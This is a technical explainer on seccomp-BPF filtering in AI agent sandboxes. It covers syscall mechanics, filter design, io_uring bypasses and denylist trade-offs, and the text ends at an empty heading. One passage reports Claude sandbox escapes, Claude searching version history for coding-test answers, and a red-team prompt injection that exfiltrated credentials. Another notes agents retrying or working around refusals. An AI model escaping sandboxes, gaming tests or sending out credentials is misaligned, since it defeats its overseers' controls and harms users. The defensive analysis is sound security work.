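# Syscall filtering with seccomp-BPF as a second layer of defence in AI agent sandboxes

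## How an agent's code reaches the kernel, and what can isolate it

Seccomp-BPF is a Linux feature that checks the requests a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and can refuse any of them. Web browsers and container systems used it long before AI agents existed. Agent developers now use it to help sandbox the commands their agents run, which means limiting what those commands can reach. They usually combine it with three other Linux mechanisms: dropped capabilities, which take away parts of the administrator's power; the no_new_privs flag, which stops a process from gaining privileges by starting another program; and namespaces, which give a group of processes its own view of files, networks and other resources. Many designers treat all four as a second layer of defence and rely mainly on a virtual machine for isolation.

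*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model produces text that names a tool and its arguments. A surrounding program, the runtime, carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next step. If one of the tools is a command line, the model's output becomes a command on a real machine. Agents need a sandbox because often nobody has reviewed that command or the code it starts.

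### A package with hostile code

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a JavaScript project. The agent runs on the developer's Linux machine, under the developer's account. It installs a missing library with npm, the usual package manager for JavaScript, and then runs the project's tests to check the fix. The library contains hostile code written to steal the cloud credentials in the developer's home directory and, if possible, take control of the whole machine.

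A package's code can run at two points. One is during installation, when the package manager can run a script included in the package, called an install hook. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which an install hook started a program that collected cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallet data, browser data and the configuration files of AI coding tools. Installing the package was enough to start the program, and it got past safeguards that npm had recently added against such attacks.

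A package's code can also run during the tests, which load the package and execute its ordinary code. In September 2026 an attacker used this method in indexed-btree, a package with millions of logged downloads. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026), the malicious code ran when a program used the package and needed no install hook. Turning off install hooks therefore does not stop all malicious package code from running.

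The model need not have made any mistake here. Installing a dependency and running the tests is what a competent engineer would do.

### One file read, into the kernel and back

A process is a program in execution, with its own memory and list of open files. In the example, npm and the test runner are separate processes, and the hostile code runs inside one of them or in a new process that it starts.

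The processor runs these programs in a restricted mode, known as user space. A process there can compute freely with its own memory, but only the kernel, which runs in the processor's privileged mode, can operate the disk, send a network packet or start another process. A process that needs one of these operations makes a system call (syscall), which is a request to the kernel. Linux has more than 300 syscalls.

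Suppose the hostile code reads the credentials file. On an ordinary 64-bit PC this takes two main system calls, one to open the file and one to read it:

1. The code calls a library function for opening files. The library puts the number of the system call (257, for the call named openat) into a processor register and the arguments into others. One argument is the memory address where the file's name is stored. The library then executes a special instruction.
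2. The instruction switches the processor to privileged mode and jumps to a fixed entry point in the kernel, which the process cannot change. If the process has a seccomp-BPF filter, the filter runs here, before the kernel begins the work of the call.
3. The kernel looks up the call number in a table and runs the matching function. This function copies the file's name out of the process's memory, finds the file and compares its permissions with the account under which the process runs. If they allow access, the kernel returns a small number, a file descriptor, which stands for the open file from then on.
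4. Back in user space, the code makes the second call, read (number 0). It passes the descriptor, the address of some free memory and a maximum length. The kernel fetches the bytes from the disk, or from a copy it already holds, puts them at that address and returns their count.
5. The processor drops back to restricted mode and the program carries on with the credentials in its memory.

Pirch and colleagues use the read call to show how narrow this interface is. Almost any attempt to read stored data goes through that call. The exception is memory mapping, where the kernel makes a file appear as part of a process's memory, but setting up the mapping also takes a system call. Hostile code therefore has to make a system call to get at a file, whether it is a script or a compiled program and however well its author has disguised it.

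The permission check in step 3 does not protect the developer. The package runs under the developer's account, which owns the credentials file, so the kernel grants the request. Linux's ordinary file permissions keep users out of one another's files, but they do not separate programs that run under the same account, whoever wrote them.

The kernel's permission checks do limit how far the hostile package can get beyond the developer's own files. The kernel waives most of these checks for root, the administrator account, which can read other users' files, change network settings and load new code into the kernel. An ordinary user can do these things only through a program such as sudo, which grants root's power for a particular task. So the package can steal the developer's credentials at once, but to take over the machine it needs either a program that gives it more privileges or a flaw in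 the kernel.

### Whose kernel answers the call

Containers and virtual machines both put a boundary around the agent's processes, and they can look much the same from inside. They differ in which kernel handles the hostile code's system calls.

Code in a container makes its system calls to the host kernel, the kernel of the physical machine. A container is a group of processes that share this kernel with everything else on the machine, while namespaces, reduced capabilities and filters isolate them. If npm and the tests run in a container, the call to open the credentials file enters the same kernel that the developer's browser and mail program use. If the container's view of the file system leaves out the home directory, the kernel can't find the file and the call returns an error. This protects against an ordinary read, but not against a package that exploits a flaw in the kernel code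 behind a call the container is allowed to make, because the attacker then controls the kernel that enforces the container's isolation.

A virtual machine (VM) imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, the guest kernel, which handles system calls from the programs inside. When a test opens a file, the guest kernel searches its own file system and, if the data isn't already in memory, requests a block from a virtual disk. The VM monitor, a host process such as Firecracker or QEMU, receives the request and makes its own system call to the host kernel to fetch the data. The hostile code cannot make system calls directly to the host kernel.

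If the package takes over the guest kernel, it has root's power inside the VM but still has to get through the VM boundary. Processor features, the hypervisor (the software that controls those features) and the VM monitor enforce that boundary. Anthropic chose to run Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, in a VM. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the VM has its own Linux kernel, file system and process table. The only user files it can access are in a workspace folder that the user selects and a settings folder. Credentials stay in the host's own store.

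Neither kind of boundary protects what the user places inside it. Anthropic says that a compromised Claude could still damage the files in the workspace folder. If the developer in the example had shared the home directory with the VM, the package could have read the credentials there too.

### Attack surface and defence in depth

A system's attack surface is the code that untrusted software can cause to run, and whose flaws it could therefore trigger. For a container, this includes every part of the host kernel that its system calls can reach, such as file systems, network protocols and memory management. Pirch and colleagues note that most kernels are written in C or C++, languages in which a small mistake can let a program overwrite memory it should not.

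The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* notes that every process has access to a large number of system calls, many of which it never uses. A test run opens files, starts processes and perhaps uses the network. It does not normally load kernel modules or set the system clock, but the code it runs can try to do either unless something blocks those calls.

A VM's host-facing attack surface is mainly the hypervisor and the emulated devices. This surface can be much smaller than the system call interface, which is one reason to prefer a VM, but its code may also have flaws.

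Defence in depth means using several layers so that the failure of one does not by itself cause the loss. For example, if the developer misconfigures the container and leaves the credentials visible, the package can read them but cannot send them out directly unless the container also has network access. The benefit depends on the layers failing for different reasons. The host kernel enforces namespaces, capabilities and seccomp filters, so a single kernel flaw can undo all three unless one of them blocks the route to the flaw.

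### Where the risk comes from, and why approval prompts are weak

Anthropic sorts the dangers of agents by source. The user may direct the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. The model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. An outside attacker may work through the tools, files and network connections the agent uses. Outside attacks include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and conventional attacks like the hostile package.

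In practice, an attacker, a user and the model can all contribute to the same harmful action. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic, acting as the attacker, tricked an employee into pasting a ready-made prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts.

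Models can also cross a boundary without any attacker. Anthropic has seen Claude escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but once they had, they misbehaved far less often than earlier models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports that Mythos 5.2 breaks out of sandboxes less.

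The simplest safeguard is to ask the user first. Claude Code originally worked this way. It could read files freely but needed approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so even an attentive user would approve most prompts, and the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also observed that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, and that this approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users did, though they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Pirch and colleagues expect the same problem with any permission system for agents, and compare it with the permission requests of phone apps.

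A permission prompt gives even an attentive user little information to judge by. In the running example, one prompt would show an install command with a package name, and another would show the command that runs the tests. Both look right, and the developer would have to know what is inside the package to refuse. Once the developer agrees, the process and everything it starts can make thousands of system calls without another prompt. Code may also run before the user has consented to anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that allowed this. In the most direct case, a project's settings file could start a command before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

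A second model can take over approving the agent's commands. Anthropic's auto mode, which does this, blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of actions that go beyond the agent's task. The company describes it as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for it.

A sandbox limits what a process can do, whatever the reason for the attempt. If credentials never enter the sandbox, nothing inside can send them out, whether the cause is a careless user, a model that does more than it was asked, or a malicious package. Sandboxing can also mean fewer interruptions for the user. When Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%.

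### What system call filtering is for

The Linux kernel documentation warns against relying on system call filtering alone, even though nearly everything a process does to the outside world takes a system call. It states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox."

For example, when the hostile package opens the credentials file, the filter receives the call number and the raw arguments, which include the address where the file's name is stored. The filter cannot read the name at that address, so it has little basis for distinguishing this call from one that opens the project's source code. Refusing every such call would prevent the theft, but it would also stop the tests from running. The documentation recommends using other hardening techniques to control a program's behaviour and where information may flow, possibly including a Linux security module. This is a kernel component, such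 as AppArmor or SELinux, that controls access to objects such as files and sockets.

Syscall filtering gives sandbox builders "a clearly defined mechanism for minimizing the exposed kernel surface", which they can use as one tool among several. The test run does not need to load a kernel module, so a filter can refuse that call before the kernel runs the code behind it. If that code has a flaw, the hostile package cannot reach it through that call.

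## What a seccomp-BPF filter does and what it can see

A seccomp-BPF filter is a short program that a process gives to the kernel. The kernel runs it at each system call, and the value it returns determines what happens to that call. To confine the hostile npm package, a sandbox would install the filter before starting npm, so that the filter is already active when the package's code first runs.

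### From strict mode to filters

Andrea Arcangeli wrote the first version of seccomp (short for "secure computing"), which entered Linux in 2005. rahalkar.dev's *Seccomp-BPF*, a programmer's guide, gives the original motive as renting out processor time, so that the owner of a computer could run a stranger's calculation without letting it touch anything else. This version, now called "strict mode", allows a process only four system calls. The process can read from files that are already open, write to them, return from a signal handler (code that runs when the kernel interrupts the process with a signal) and exit. If it makes any other call, the kernel kills it.

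Strict mode suits a program that reads numbers from a pipe, computes and writes the answer back, but not a test run, which has to open files and start other processes. Even exiting takes some care, because the C library's exit function calls exit_group rather than _exit and, of the two, strict mode permits only _exit, according to the Linux manual page *seccomp(2)*.

Linux 3.5 added a filter mode to seccomp in 2012. It lets a process supply its own rules instead of accepting four fixed calls. The process writes these rules as a program in BPF (Berkeley Packet Filter), a simple instruction language that network tools were already using to select packets. Linux now has two versions of BPF, and seccomp uses the older one, "classic" BPF. Jonathan Corbet (2026) explains in LWN.net's *Weekly Edition for January 22, 2026* that this is because unprivileged processes may use classic BPF, whereas the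 newer "extended" version requires a special privilege. A sandbox started by an ordinary user can therefore install a filter without the administrator's help.

Classic BPF is a small language with two 32-bit registers for calculation, a limit of 4,096 instructions per filter, and jumps that only go forward (Perot, 2024, *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*). A filter therefore can't loop, and every run ends after a limited number of steps. This matters because the kernel has to run the filter on behalf of a process it does not trust.

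A process installs a filter with the seccomp system call or the older prctl. The kernel accepts the filter only if it is a valid BPF program and the process either has set no_new_privs or holds the powerful CAP_SYS_ADMIN capability.

### The 64 bytes a filter receives

Each time the kernel runs a filter, it supplies one read-only record, which the kernel's source code names struct seccomp_data. The record is 64 bytes long. When the hostile package tries to open the credentials file on an ordinary 64-bit PC, it looks like this:

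| Field | Bytes | What it holds | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| nr | 0–3 | The number of the system call | 257, for openat |
| arch | 4–7 | A code for the processor architecture | 0xC000003E, for 64-bit x86 |
| instruction_pointer | 8–15 | The memory address of the instruction that made the call | Usually an address in the C library |
| args[0] to args[5] | 16–63 | Six arguments of 64 bits each | A starting directory, the address of the file's name, flags and permissions; the last two are unused |

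The record does not include the name of the program, the user's account or any earlier system call. The filter stores no state between runs, so the same 64-byte record always produces the same result. A filter therefore cannot implement a rule such as "no network connections after the process has opened the credentials file".

Most filters check the call number and, for some calls, the arguments. The arguments matter because a few system calls do many different jobs. Programs use ioctl, for example, to change terminal settings and to send commands to a graphics card, and one of its arguments is a number that selects the job. A filter can allow some of those numbers and refuse the rest.

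Checking an argument is harder than checking a call number. Each argument has 64 bits and the BPF registers have 32, so a full comparison takes two loads and two tests. If a system call expects a 32-bit number, the kernel also ignores the upper half of the field, but the filter still receives it. A filter that refuses one 64-bit value can therefore miss a call with the same lower half and a different upper half, even though the kernel treats both calls alike. *seccomp(2)* gives this kind of mismatch as one reason to list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden.

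Filter authors also have to write rules for system calls, not for the library functions that programmers normally use. The system call behind a function can have a different name, and it can change. In glibc, the usual C library on Linux, the open function used to make the open system call, but since version 2.26 it has made openat instead. A filter written for the old behaviour could break a program, or fail to stop it, after a routine library update. A few functions, such as those that read the clock, often don't trigger the filter at all, because they get their answer from memory that the kernel shares with the process and make no system call.

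A filter's author can compare the instruction pointer with the process's memory map to allow a call from one part of a program and refuse the same call from another. *seccomp(2)* advises also restricting the calls that change the memory map, since a program could otherwise undermine the check.

### A filter that refuses ptrace

Debuggers use the system call ptrace to inspect and control another process. Hostile code could use it to interfere with the developer's other programs, and most test runs don't need it. The following filter refuses ptrace and allows everything else. It adapts an example in *seccomp(2)*, with the BPF instructions written out in words:

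```
0  Load the arch field.
1  If it equals 0xC000003E, continue. Otherwise go to 7.
2  Load the nr field.
3  If it is greater than 0x3FFFFFFF, go to 7. Otherwise continue.
4  If it equals 101, continue. Otherwise go to 6.
5  Return ERRNO with error number 1.
6  Return ALLOW.
7  Return KILL_PROCESS.
```

Instruction 0 copies the architecture code into the accumulator, the register in which BPF makes its comparisons. Instruction 1 compares it with the code for 64-bit x86. If they differ, the filter jumps to instruction 7 and the kernel kills the process.

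Instruction 2 replaces the architecture code in the accumulator with the call number. Instruction 3 rejects very large call numbers, which belong to a variant of the 64-bit interface. Instruction 4 checks whether the call number is 101, which is ptrace on this architecture.

If the number is 101, instruction 5 makes the kernel skip the call and return error number 1, "operation not permitted", to the program. The program keeps running and can handle the error like any other. For all other numbers, instruction 6 allows the call.

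For an ordinary read call, syscall number 0, the filter runs instructions 0 to 4 and then 6, six in total. For a ptrace call it also runs six, ending at instruction 5. For a call in the 32-bit convention it runs only three, ending at instruction 7.

Few people write the BPF code by hand. The libseccomp library accepts rules by system call name and generates the code, including the architecture check.

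### Why a filter must check the architecture

The meaning of a system call number depends on the calling convention. Linux on a 64-bit PC accepts calls in the older 32-bit convention as well as the 64-bit one, even from an otherwise 64-bit program. For example, number 5 means open in the 32-bit convention, but in the 64-bit convention it means fstat, which returns a file's size and other details.

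Suppose a filter allows call 5, because the tests need fstat, and refuses every 64-bit call that can open a file. If the filter checks only the call number, a process can still open a file by using call 5 under the 32-bit convention. The Linux kernel documentation describes the failure to check the convention as the biggest pitfall in using seccomp filters. The ptrace filter avoids it in instruction 1, but this also kills any genuine 32-bit program that runs in the sandbox.

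On x86, the architecture code alone doesn't identify the calling convention, because x32 calls share the code 0xC000003E with ordinary 64-bit calls. The x32 convention marks its calls by setting one high bit in the call number. Without instruction 3, a process could add that bit to 101, and the comparison in instruction 4 would not match.

Kernels before Linux 5.4 also accepted some calls, including ptrace, under extra numbers that should not have worked, and the filter above would have let one of those numbers through. Newer kernels return an error for these numbers. A filter that lists the permitted calls is safer against such faults, because an unexpected number matches nothing on the list.

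### What the kernel does with the result

A filter returns a 32-bit value. The upper half selects an action, and the lower half can carry extra data, such as the error number in the ptrace filter. Linux defines eight actions. In the kernel's source code their names begin with SECCOMP_RET_. The table lists them in order of precedence, highest first:

| Action | What happens | Does the call run? |
|---|---|---|
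| KILL_PROCESS | The kernel ends the whole process | No |
| KILL_THREAD | The kernel ends only the thread that made the call | No |
| TRAP | The kernel sends the thread a signal, SIGSYS, which the program can catch and handle | No |
| ERRNO | The program receives the error number that the filter chose | No |
| USER_NOTIF | The kernel passes the call to a supervisor process | The supervisor decides |
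| TRACE | The kernel notifies a debugger-like process, the tracer, which can change or skip the call | The tracer decides |
| LOG | The kernel records the call in a log | Yes |
| ALLOW | Nothing further | Yes |

KILL_THREAD, the older of the two kill actions, ends a single thread, which is one of several strands of execution that can run in the same process and share its memory. Killing a thread partway through its work may leave the others with inconsistent data, so *seccomp(2)* discourages using this action on a program with several threads. Linux 4.14 added KILL_PROCESS, which avoids the problem by ending the whole process. The kernel also kills the process if a filter returns an action the kernel doesn't recognise, so this mistake blocks the call.

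If a filter returns USER_NOTIF or TRACE and no supervisor or tracer is attached, the call fails with an error. Before Linux 4.8, the kernel did not rerun the filters after a tracer changed a call, so a process that could trace another could get a forbidden call past the filter. The Linux kernel documentation still describes this as current behaviour, whereas *seccomp(2)* limits it to the older kernels.

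Developers use LOG to find out which calls a program needs. They run the program with a filter that logs every call, then write the real filter from the log. A call that the program makes only in rare circumstances may be missing from the log, in which case the finished filter will break the program the first time it makes that call.

#### Two filters that disagree

A process can have several filters at once. For example, a web server in a Docker container can install its own filter in addition to Docker's (rahalkar.dev). The kernel runs all the filters at every system call, newest first, and follows the result with the highest precedence.

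For example, a test runner inside a container with the ptrace filter above might install a second filter. The new filter allows ptrace, because some tests use a debugger, and returns KILL_PROCESS for socket, the call that prepares a network connection. When a test calls ptrace, the newer filter returns ALLOW and the older one returns ERRNO. ERRNO is higher in the table, so the call fails with error 1. When a test calls socket, the newer filter returns KILL_PROCESS and the older one returns ALLOW, so the kernel kills the process. The kernel still runs the older filter before it does so, because stopping early would complicate its code for a rare case.

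If both filters return ERRNO with different error numbers, the program receives the number from the newer filter. The call fails either way.

Because of this order, a filter added by a program inside the container can block a call that a supervisor would have approved. If the container's filter sends the call to the supervisor but the program's filter returns ERRNO for it, ERRNO takes precedence, so the call fails and the kernel never notifies the supervisor.

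### Inheritance, and why nobody can take a filter off

A child process inherits its parent's filters. The filters also stay in place when a process replaces its program with another, which is how a shell starts npm. In the running example, the sandbox installs a filter and starts the shell. The shell starts npm, npm starts the package's install hook, and the hook starts a program that searches for credentials. All of them run under the original filter, although none of them installed it and the last two were not known in advance.

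A filter applies to the thread that installs it and to any threads or processes it later starts, but not to other threads that are already running. The TSYNC option applies the filter to all of the process's threads together. If one thread can't take the filter, for example because it has installed a different one of its own, the kernel applies the new filter to none of them and reports which thread caused the failure. A sandbox that installs its filter before the untrusted program starts avoids this problem.

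Linux has no operation for removing or loosening a filter. The code that sets up an agent's sandbox and the code that runs inside it usually belong to the same user account, so the kernel would have little basis for letting only one of them remove a filter. A hostile package in the sandbox can add filters if the existing ones allow the call that installs them. The kernel applies the result with the highest precedence, so an ALLOW from the package's filter can't override a refusal from the sandbox's. All the filters on a thread together may not exceed 32,768 instructions, counting a small overhead for each filter.

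A filter applies only to the process that installs it and that process's descendants. If the hostile package can contact a service that was already running outside the sandbox and get it to open a file, the service makes the system call. The kernel then applies the service's filters, if it has any, and not the package's.

An administrator can check whether a process has a filter by reading the Seccomp field in /proc/[process number]/status, which shows the mode. Suitably privileged tools can also extract the filter itself.

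### Arguments without the memory behind them

A filter can check whether a process is trying to read or write a file, but not which file, because it receives only a pointer to the file's name (the address where the name is stored) and cannot follow it. For the same reason, it can't check which program a process is trying to start or which network address it is trying to contact. A filter can stop a process from creating internet sockets altogether, because the kind of socket is a plain number, but it can't allow connections to npm's package server and refuse all others.

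The designers of seccomp imposed this limit to prevent a program from changing data after the filter has checked it. Suppose a filter could read file names. One thread of the hostile package could call openat with the address of a harmless name, such as the project's readme. After the filter approves the name, but before the kernel makes its own copy, a second thread could write the path of the credentials file at the same address. The kernel would then open a file that the filter never checked.

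Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem because the data can change between the check and the use. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it was common in earlier systems that intercepted system calls. Seccomp filters avoid it because the kernel copies the argument values out of the process's reach before the filter runs. Supervisor processes that work with USER_NOTIF can read a program's memory, so the problem returns for them.

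A seccomp-BPF filter can check the number of a file descriptor but cannot tell what the descriptor refers to. rahalkar.dev presents a filter that allows the write call only for descriptors 1 and 2, which are normally a program's standard output and error messages, and recommends the pattern for preventing data theft. The filter does stop the example program from writing to a file it has opened, but it is a weak defence against theft because it allows other calls that send data, including writev and sendto. A process can also make descriptor 1 refer to a different file or connection, and the filter will still allow writes to it.

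### Requests that go through io_uring

Linux programs that handle a lot of input and output can use io_uring to avoid the overhead of a separate system call for each operation. The program first makes the io_uring_setup system call to create a ring, which is a pair of queues in memory. It writes requests into one queue and collects the results from the other. A request can open a file, read from it, create a socket or send data, and the program can submit a whole batch of requests with one further system call.

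A seccomp filter runs when the program creates an io_uring ring and when it submits a batch of requests through a system call. The individual requests are in a queue in memory that the filter can't read. Corbet describes io_uring as "for all practical purposes, an independent system-call API". If a filter refuses openat and socket but allows io_uring, a program can open files and create sockets through the ring without making either call. Corbet concludes that access to io_uring almost certainly lets a program get around its seccomp sandbox entirely.

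For years the only remedy was to forbid io_uring altogether. In January 2026, io_uring's maintainer, Jens Axboe, acknowledged the complaint in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions*. He wrote that seccomp was designed around classic system calls, which left Docker and similar software little choice but to disable io_uring. io_uring had its own restriction feature, but it could only turn whole types of operation on or off, and only for a ring that already existed and was not yet active. A container system could not use it to limit rings that its programs would create later.

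Recent kernels support separate filters for io_uring. Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, submitted the feature in February, and Thorsten Leemhuis, who follows kernel development, confirmed that the kernel developers merged it for Linux 7.0. A sandbox can register these filters for a process before starting an untrusted program, and they apply to every ring that the program and its child processes create. The filters use classic BPF so that unprivileged sandboxes can install them, and, as with seccomp, later filters can only tighten the rules.

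The new io_uring filters, unlike seccomp filters, run after the kernel has copied a request's data into its own memory. The process can't change that copy, so the filter can safely check values passed through a pointer. For example, openat2, a newer call for opening files, takes its options as a block of memory. A seccomp filter can't read these options, but an io_uring filter can when the same operation arrives through a ring.

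An io_uring filter still doesn't receive the file's name. The manual page *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)* lists the available fields as of May 2026. For opening a file, these are the flags, the permissions for a new file and the rules for following paths. For creating a socket, they are the address family, the type and the protocol. For all other operations, the filter receives little more than the type of operation. It can allow an operation or refuse it with an error, but it can't kill the process. An option refuses every type of operation that has no filter, which turns the filters into a list of permitted operations.

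A sandbox that allows io_uring now has to maintain two sets of rules, one for system calls and one for rings, and keep them consistent. It also has to register the ring filters early, because they don't affect existing rings. The ring filter code is also new, and a kernel change of 31 March 2026, in the copy of the source at git.radix-linux.su (2026), fixed a bug where a failed attempt to add restrictions cleared the existing ones. For an agent that installs packages and runs tests, refusing io_uring_setup is still simpler, unless the project's own code depends on io_uring.

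### What filtering costs

A filter adds work to every system call, so its total overhead depends on how many calls a program makes and how many instructions the filter runs per call. Perot measured this overhead in 2024 for gVisor, a sandbox that handles a program's system calls in an ordinary process instead of passing them to the host kernel. gVisor puts a seccomp filter on that process as a second layer of defence. The filter used nearly half of the permitted 4,096 instructions, and many of its rules checked arguments.

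Perot timed the build of a software library in three setups: without gVisor, with unmodified gVisor, and with gVisor under an empty filter that allowed everything. Compared with the empty filter, the real one added up to 3.4 seconds, or about 3.6% of the total time. This was roughly 15% of the slowdown that gVisor caused. In some other tests the share was smaller. These figures exclude the time added by having any filter at all. Perot noted that even an empty filter was slower than none and suspected an inefficiency in the kernel.

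Linux already provided much of the possible saving. Since version 5.11, the kernel has checked each new filter for call numbers that the filter always allows without looking at the arguments or the instruction pointer, and it skips the filter for those calls. In the ptrace filter, this covers every ordinary 64-bit call except ptrace. A filter that decides by number alone therefore adds little overhead, and most of the remaining overhead comes from rules that check arguments.

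gVisor's developers concentrated on those rules. In one database test, its process made about 1.55 million system calls, and more than half were futex, which threads use to wait for one another. The filter checks the arguments of futex, so the kernel can't skip it. The developers moved the test for futex to the front, arranged the rarer calls so that the filter could find them by repeatedly halving the list, and removed duplicate checks. The filter shrank to less than a quarter of its former size, and the time spent on filtering fell by about 29%. The whole build became only about 1% faster, as one would expect from saving 29% of 3.6%.

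rahalkar.dev puts the overhead of typical filters below 1%, even for programs that make many system calls, but does not identify the benchmarks behind the figure. Perot's measurements are older, and they come from a sandbox with an unusually elaborate filter, so an agent's test run under a simple list of call numbers should lose less than gVisor did.

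## Choosing which system calls to refuse

A seccomp filter can either refuse every system call that is not on an allowlist or refuse only the calls on a denylist.

The choice between a denylist and an allowlist matters most for system calls that the filter's author did not consider. The source code of ai-jail, a sandbox for AI coding agents, gives an example. Linux 5.2 added a second set of system calls for mounting file systems, which do the same work as the older `mount` call. A denylist that names only `mount` lets a program use the newer calls after a kernel upgrade, while an allowlist written before Linux 5.2 refuses them because they are not on it.

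An allowlist is therefore safer if its author knows what the program does. A web server makes much the same calls every day, so its developer can log them and write the list from the log. A coding agent's calls vary with its task. In the running example it installs a JavaScript library and runs tests, but the next task may need a Rust compiler, a Java build or a debugger. The agent picks these tools after the sandbox has started, and by then nobody can loosen the filter.

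ai-jail uses a denylist for this reason. A comment in its code explains that agents "invoke arbitrary compilers, language runtimes, and tools whose syscall needs are unpredictable". Rustbox's *Seccomp Filtering*, the documentation of a sandbox for code in several languages, makes the same argument from experience with updates. The calls that the Java runtime makes change between minor versions, so an allowlist that fits one version can break the next. Rustbox also puts the number of different system calls that Python makes while starting up at more than 100, though it publishes no measurement.

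### Docker's allowlist and two denylists

Docker's default profile is an allowlist, but it refuses about as many calls as the denylists in ai-jail and Rustbox. It allows so many calls because it has to suit almost any program that might run in a container. According to Docker's documentation, the profile disables around 44 of more than 300 calls and is "moderately protective". ai-jail 0.9.0 refuses 43 calls on an ordinary PC, or 48 in its stricter lockdown mode. Rustbox's documentation gives the total as 51 but lists 42.

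The lists overlap heavily, but they differ on some calls and on how the filter responds:

| System calls | Docker's default profile | ai-jail 0.9.0 | Rustbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| mount | Error | Error | Kill |
| The kernel keyring, which stores keys and tokens | Error | Error | Kill |
| io_uring | Error | Error | Error |
| ptrace | Allowed on Linux 4.8 and later | Error | Kill |
| mbind and set_mempolicy, which control where memory is placed | Error | Allowed, except in lockdown mode | Kill |
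| clock_adjtime, which can change the system clock | Error | Allowed | Not listed |
| A call that Linux adds later | Error | Allowed | Allowed |

Docker's documentation gives a reason for each refusal. Docker refuses some calls because they affect things that namespaces do not separate, such as the keyring and the system clock. A container that changed the time would change it for the whole machine. Docker also refuses open_by_handle_at, which opens a file without using its path, because it caused an old container breakout. Docker refuses personality, which makes Linux imitate other Unix systems, because the code behind it is poorly tested and could contain many flaws. It refuses io_uring because of a series of vulnerabilities that let programs break out of containers.

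ai-jail's reasons start from what a compromised agent might attempt. Loading a kernel module would give it control of the kernel. The mount calls could bring back files that the sandbox had hidden. With ptrace, it could read credentials out of another process's memory. ai-jail also refuses userfaultfd, bpf and perf_event_open, which attackers have often used to make other kernel flaws easier to exploit.

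Docker's documentation names a required capability for more than half of the calls in its table. An ordinary container lacks most of these capabilities, so the kernel would refuse the call even without a filter. The filter still helps because it stops the call before the kernel runs any of the code that implements it. The filter matters more for calls that need no special privilege, such as those for io_uring and the keyring.

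Some differences are matters of judgement. ai-jail normally allows mbind and set_mempolicy because the Java and Go runtimes can have legitimate uses for them. Rustbox also supports Java, yet it kills any process that makes either call. Other differences look like oversights. ai-jail refuses three calls that can change the system clock but not clock_adjtime, which can also change it. The capability check still prevents an ordinary user from changing the time with clock_adjtime, so the omission does little harm, but any denylist can miss a call in this way.

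The lists partly reflect past kernel flaws. Rustbox cites two vulnerabilities in io_uring, CVE-2021-41073 and CVE-2023-2598, and one in the keyring, CVE-2016-0728. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) But these examples were chosen after the flaws were known. Neither project, nor Docker's documentation, gives the share of known kernel flaws that its list would have made unreachable. Calculating that share would also require counting the flaws reachable through the calls that the list allows.

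### Returning an error or killing the process

Many programs respond to an error by trying something else. Rustbox notes that language runtimes test for features such as io_uring when they start, and use an older method if the feature is missing. Killing the process at that point would end a harmless program that was only checking what the kernel supports.

The error number that the filter returns also matters. EPERM means the program lacks permission, while ENOSYS means the kernel does not have the call. Since version 2.34, the C library glibc has started threads and processes with clone3, a newer form of the clone call. If clone3 fails with ENOSYS, glibc falls back to clone, but if it fails with EPERM, glibc does not fall back and multithreaded programs stop working. ai-jail answers every forbidden call with EPERM, so it has to allow clone3.

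Rustbox's response depends on which system call it blocks. It returns ENOSYS for io_uring, and EPERM for personality and for two calls that crash handlers use to read and write process memory. It kills the process for calls it classifies as attack-related, such as ptrace, bpf and mount.

Killing the process stops hostile code from trying one forbidden call after another within it. Rustbox describes this as giving "no second chances", but an agent can unintentionally give the code another chance. If the filter kills the test runner when a hostile package calls ptrace, the agent learns that the command ended abnormally, but often not which call was responsible. It may well run the tests again, which loads the package in a new process, and the filter keeps no record of the first attempt. To prevent repeated attempts, the program that runs the agent has to notice the killed process and end the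 session or ask the user.

After an error, the agent may try a workaround, such as running the command with sudo, switching to another tool or changing the code that failed. This helps if the filter refused a harmless call, but it is risky if the refusal was deliberate.

Joos and Pradel (2026) compared how refusing a system call and killing the process affect an agent's ordinary work. Their system, AgentBouncer, refuses individual system calls with a permission error, while an earlier system, AgentSentinel, kills the process after a suspicious event. When there was no attack, AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one system call in 3.42% of the agent's tool calls, but only 0.25% of tool calls failed as a result. AgentSentinel wrongly intervened in 2.48% of tool calls, and all of those calls failed.

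The difference comes from how well ordinary tools cope with errors. For example, `ls` opens `/etc/passwd` to look up the names of file owners. If it cannot open the file, it prints user numbers and finishes normally. Even so, the killed processes did not noticeably reduce the number of tasks solved, because the agent tried again. Unlike a plain seccomp filter, AgentBouncer also adds a note to the tool's output explaining its model's refusals to the agent.

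### Docker's response to Copy Fail

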